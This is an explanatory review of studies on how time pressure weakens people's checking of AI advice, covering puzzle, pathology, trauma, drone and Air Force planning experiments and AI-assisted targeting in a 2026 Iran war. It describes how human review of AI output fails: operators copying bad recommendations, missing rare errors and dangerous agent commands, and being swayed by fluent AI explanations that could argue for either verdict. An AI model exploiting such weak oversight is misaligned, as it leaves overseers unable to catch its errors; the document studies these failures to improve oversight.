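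In the main experiment, 316 people each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half had two timers, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 s per puzzle and turned red when the time ran out. Accuracy in the table is a score from 0 to 1, with half a mark for a second-best medicine. Over-reliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people copied.

| Advice | Clock | Accuracy | Time per puzzle | Over-reliance |
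|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 s | – |
| Before own answer | No | 0.77 | 76 s | 0.41 |
| After own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 s | 0.36 |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| Before own answer | Yes | 0.74 | 41 s | 0.59 |
| After own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 s | 0.44 |

Seeing the advice first made no reliable difference when people weren't under time pressure. When they were, those who saw it first answered 14 seconds sooner and followed far more of the bad recommendations. Their accuracy was about the same, probably because they also followed more of the good ones.

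The better order depends on how serious a mistake would be. At these speeds, a person who sees the advice first gets through 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and copies about seven bad recommendations, while a person who answers first gets through 22 and copies about four. Showing the advice first therefore suits a long queue of minor decisions, and answering first suits decisions where a single copied mistake could kill someone. People did much better with either order than with no advice, because time pressure hurt unaided people's performance most.

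An earlier experiment by the same researchers found a weaker effect. They switched time pressure on and off every five minutes for 159 people. When people saw the advice first, time pressure raised over-reliance only from 0.51 to 0.56, a difference that could be due to chance. People kept working quickly after the time pressure ended, which may have hidden the difference. If operators do the same, a rushed hour could also affect how well they check advice in the hour after it.

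People who copied many bad AI recommendations in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. On hard timed puzzles, this group scored 0.55 when they saw the advice first and 0.70 when they had to answer first. The others did equally well either way. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that software could require an answer before showing advice only for the people who benefit. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify these people in advance, so the software would have to observe how they work.

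The participants were not experts, the only reward for accuracy was a small bonus for the best performer, and the AI gave poor advice in 40 per cent of cases. People would probably check advice from a more reliable assistant less.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Experts also rely more on advice when time is short, but the one direct measurement shows only a small increase. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology specialists, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked alone first, then judged the same images two weeks later with an estimate from an AI program. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, and the picture blurred after three-quarters of that time.

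The researchers measured reliance by how far each specialist moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

A reliance score of 0 means the specialist ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. Average reliance was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. If a specialist first said 30 per cent and the AI said 50 per cent, they would typically settle on 39.8 per cent without a countdown and 41 per cent with one. The difference is statistically reliable, but it would seldom change a diagnosis by itself.

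The specialists were also more accurate with the AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. Their error with the AI and ten seconds was smaller than their error alone with no time limit. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the round with AI always came second.

An average can hide important errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 28 people's estimates, checking whether each fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for a common DNA test. People abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 cases (about 7 per cent) and corrected a wrong one after right advice in 29, so by this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good.

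There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. The specialists' errors in these cases averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Experience mattered about as much as the countdown. Each step up, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a 0.06 drop in reliance.

Agreement between the specialist and the AI was sometimes misleading. When both had made a similar mistake, specialists appeared to give the AI's estimate more weight and rated their confidence at 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24 when the two estimates were far apart. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen this effect, but the effect was slightly weaker under time pressure. The weights are uncertain because the influence of two similar estimates is hard to separate statistically. A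 second opinion offers little protection against error if it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first.

### Trauma doctors who decide before the advice arrives

In an emergency, doctors may decide on treatment before a computer makes a recommendation. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 trauma providers 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. Twenty worked in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. A recorded voice described each patient for about 90 s, and the participants had until 30 s after it stopped to decide on treatments such as a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

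In some cases, a display summarized the main findings as the voice reported them. In others, it also recommended treatments once the voice had finished, and a quarter of those recommendations were deliberately wrong. With both the summary and the recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI, and decisions took no longer. The improvement with the summary alone was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

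In a third of the decisions with recommendations, the doctors had answered and moved on before the advice appeared. When advice arrived in time, doctors who had already chosen an answer seldom changed it, and they ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice into a mistake. They corrected a wrong answer after right advice in 15 of 66 cases, and switched from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice in 2 of 31.

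The recommendations probably explain only part of the benefit. Answers that participants settled on before the advice appeared were 64 per cent correct in cases with a recommendation and 55 per cent correct in cases with only a summary, although the two displays were identical up to that point.

Mastrianni and colleagues also discuss two earlier experiments that help explain why the doctors behaved differently from the puzzle solvers. In one, people saw an AI prediction at the start, and those with less time moved less far from wrong predictions. In the other, people answered before seeing the advice, and those with less time changed their answers less. Time pressure may therefore make people stick with whichever judgement came first, the AI's or their own. This would also fit the pathologists' results, since they saw the AI's estimate as soon as they opened the image. However, none of these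 studies tested experts while varying both the time limit and whether the advice came before or after their own judgement, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

### Fast and slow assistants

If the first judgement has an advantage, a slower assistant might leave people more independent. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*. Seventeen people watched a dark landscape from a simulated drone and had 2.5 s to classify each object as a target or a non-target. A fast assistant coloured the aiming mark red or blue at once and was right 78 per cent of the time. A slow one took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 s and was right 90 per cent.

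When the cue was wrong, people gave the right answer 50.2 per cent of the time with the fast assistant and 61.1 per cent with the slow one. There were only two possible answers, so a person who obeyed every wrong cue would have scored 0 per cent. "Blind compliance", the paper's term for the reaction to fast wrong cues, is therefore too strong. The paper describes the reaction to slow ones as conflict and hesitation.

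People were right 87.1 per cent of the time after correct cues from the fast assistant and 90.3 per cent after correct cues from the slow one. Using the formula at the start of this section, overall accuracy was about 79 per cent with the fast assistant and 87 per cent with the slow one. The assistants alone would have scored 78 and 90 per cent. Human checking therefore raised accuracy by about one percentage point with the fast assistant and lowered it by nearly three with the slow one, even though people resisted the slow assistant's mistakes better.

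The experiment can't show that speed caused the difference, because the fast assistant was also less accurate. Some people may also have answered before the slow cue appeared and so never had to resist it. The paper also describes its method inconsistently. In one passage, the workload is the same in all six blocks and the assistant varies, but in another, the blocks are divided between low and high workload.

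Baker and colleagues then combined the recorded answers into simulated teams. After wrong cues, teams of eight were right 74 per cent of the time with the fast assistant and 100 per cent with the slow one. The researchers argue that instant cues led everyone into the same mistakes, so adding people did not cancel them out. This is a danger whenever several operators share one source of advice. But it does not explain the 100 per cent, because eight people who are each independently right 61 per cent of the time would reach only about 73 per cent by majority vote. The simulation gave quicker answers more weight, and the quickest may have come before the slow cue.

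### What each remedy costs in time

Most ways to reduce over-reliance slow people down, so a designer has to weigh the added seconds against the errors prevented. The table compares the experiments, although their tasks were too different for a strict ranking.

| Change | Study | Extra time per decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show advice after the person's own answer | Swaroop and colleagues | 14 s | People copied 44% of bad advice instead of 59% |
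| Remove the clock but still show advice first | Swaroop and colleagues | 35 s | People copied 41% of bad advice instead of 59% |
| Show advice at the end of a spoken briefing | Mastrianni and colleagues | None measured | Wrong advice reversed 2 of 31 right answers |
| Delay advice by about a second | Baker and colleagues | 0.9–1.6 s | 61% right after wrong cues instead of 50%, with a more accurate assistant |

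Asking people to answer first achieved nearly as much as removing the time limit, in less than half the time. In the trauma study, the doctors formed their own view during the briefing, so their independent judgement took no extra time. A driverless car could similarly send its remote assistant the picture at once, while its software is still comparing routes, and its recommendation a few seconds later. This doesn't work if there are only two seconds in total. In that case, giving permission in advance, with tight limits, is more honest than asking for an approval that nobody has time to consider.

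Explanations can fail to help people check AI advice under a deadline. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong for half the reviews. Some participants also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT, but this was no evidence that the verdict was right, because ChatGPT could generate an explanation for either verdict.

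These explanations improved accuracy overall. But when people had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn a bonus, those shown the explanations corrected fewer of their own mistakes and abandoned more of their right answers. The time limit had no clear effect on people who saw no explanations or saw highlighted words instead. People can read a fluent argument faster than they can check it, which may be why the explanations worked badly under the time limit.

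People also rushed more than they needed to. They took about 30 s per review with no limit, but only 20 s when the limit was 30 s. This is a drawback of giving operators a deadline. Stating the deadline as a clock time may put less pressure on them than a running countdown, but none of these experiments compared the two.

Operators may not learn from experience when to distrust a machine. In a naval game described in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people divided five aircraft between attack and defence, with one AI adviser for each role. They had 30 s for every decision and learned the final result only after up to seven minutes. Players changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one, but they often blamed the wrong adviser. In real operations, where results may take days to emerge and many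 systems contribute, operators would probably learn more from reviewing individual decisions than from the outcome.

### The US Air Force's planning trials

Military staff often have to choose among plans, which take much longer to check than a coloured cue. In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI planning software in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes the third trial, held in Las Vegas with American, Canadian and British operators. Seven development teams built tools that proposed courses of action, such as a route for a bomber and the refuelling, surveillance and other support it would need.

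The software produced its options in less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The Air Force counted 97 per cent of the best system's options as viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of people's options.

These numbers are striking, but they compare the best system with typical people. Henley doesn't report the other systems' results, how many options there were or who judged them. The article comes from the Air Force's public affairs staff, and its figures don't quite agree. It calls the software "up to 90% faster", although one minute is about 95 per cent less than 19 minutes. People simulated the effects of weather by hand. One operator described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that were useful as a starting point, which suggests that somebody still had to finish them.

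The 19 minutes and the one minute both measure how long it took to make the options. They do not include the time a commander needs to review them, and reviewing may become the slowest stage once software has shortened the rest. The second DASH trial, in July 2025, shows how far apart the two can be. Its task was to match weapons to targets. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on a par with people's. (The US Department of Defense now uses the name Department of War.)

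This comes to about 300 solutions per problem. At 10 seconds each, an operator would need 50 minutes to check the solutions to one problem, and nearly 17 hours to check everything that one company's software produced in an hour. Only 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, though a correction would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, about 90 of the 300 solutions would have been invalid.

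In practice, the software would rank the 300 options and show the operator perhaps the best five, which would take 50 s to check at the same pace. But no person would have seen the other 295, so the operator would be approving a choice that the software had largely made. The operator needs to know what raises an option's rank and what the ranking leaves out, such as risk to civilians or to a later operation.

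A high success rate also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. If 97 per cent of options are sound, an operator sees a flawed one only about once in every 33. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, people missed more of the dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. Trained officers may do better, and the Air Force could test this by slipping known bad plans into a trial and counting how many the operators reject.

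Commanders could also use the time saved to check the software's options better. If the software makes three options in a minute and the commander still has 19 minutes, each option can get six minutes of review. The process could then be both faster and more careful than the old one, but that depends on whether commanders use the saved minutes to check options or to handle more decisions.

### Warnings about AI-assisted targeting

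On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Directive 3000.09 doesn't resolve this concern, because it sets no minimum time for human judgement. A vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign had raised a similar point in March, asking to what degree people review the targets on machine-produced lists, and verify their legality and military value, before authorising an attack (Malay Mail, 2026).

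The dispute centres on the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. That day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) puts the dead at 157 or more, including 120 schoolchildren, while The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) puts them at 165. A preliminary Pentagon report found that the United States was responsible and that the bombing was unintentional, according to a New York Times story summarised by Newswav. By mid-July, the Pentagon had made no official statement.

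US officials confirmed that US forces used AI in the campaign to process intelligence and help analysts identify potential targets, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, names the software as the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir and running Anthropic's Claude.

Nobody has established that AI contributed to the school strike. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found no confirmation either way. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* summarises later reporting, which suggests that outdated intelligence was the more likely cause. This would fit the building's former use as a military base. Military Times quotes the director of a Ukrainian drone company, who has no inside knowledge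 of the strike but thinks it looks like a failure of targeting rather than of AI.

If old intelligence was the cause, giving the approving officer more time might not have prevented the strike. An officer who checks a target against the same outdated record used to choose it will find that they match. In the formula, c depends on having both an independent way to detect the mistake and enough time to use it. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado also had little to check their system against. A recent satellite image, or a warning that nobody had updated the record for years, could help more than an extra minute with the same information.

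The pace of the campaign is still a reason for concern. CIGI puts the number of targets struck in the first 24 hours at about 1,000. At that rate, one review team working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each target, and ten teams would have about 14 minutes. These figures don't show how long anyone actually spent, because planners may have selected and checked many of the targets weeks earlier. To judge the review, a critic would need to know the number of reviewers, the time they spent on each target, the evidence they opened and the share of targets they rejected.

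Such records may not exist. When the United States was pressed about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. An organisation that can't tell which decisions involved AI can't measure over-reliance on it. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

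### The case for speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, argues that AI lets leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In a statement broadcast by Democracy Now!, he said that the tools do in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that people will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. KTVZ reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised Maven for replacing eight or nine separate systems that people had to move data between by hand.

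Speed can also determine whether an attack is possible. A person quoted by The National argues that forces may have only a limited window to strike a particular individual. If an army takes an hour to confirm a missile launcher's location, the launcher may have moved by then, and may already have fired. Slow decisions can therefore also lead to deaths, including those of civilians.

These arguments are strongest for moving targets and incoming attacks, and much weaker for buildings, which stay where they are. If a building isn't being used to launch an attack, taking an hour to check who occupies it will rarely mean losing the chance to strike it later. Which work the software speeds up also matters. Moving data between eight systems by hand involves no judgement, so automating it removes no human judgement from the decision. Cooper's assurance that people make the final decision doesn't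 resolve the critics' concern, because they accept that a person approves each strike but doubt that the approval involves enough checking.

Summers accepts that Western militaries can't select targets at machine speed under their present form of human oversight, but concludes that they should redesign the oversight instead of abandoning it. He says allied governments should agree now, before they fully integrate the software, on which judgements must remain human.

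He illustrates this with British practice, in which a legal adviser says whether the armed forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser says whether they should. A lawful strike can still divide a coalition or turn a local community against the forces that depend on it for intelligence. No fixed rule settles the policy question, so it is poorly suited to automation, and the time that software saves elsewhere is well spent on it.

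Summers also wants the technology that speeds up targeting to be used to improve the checks on it. For instance, software could hold back any fixed target that is near a school or hospital, or whose intelligence is older than a set limit, until someone has checked it against a new image. Most targets would pass without delay, leaving reviewers more time for those where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm.
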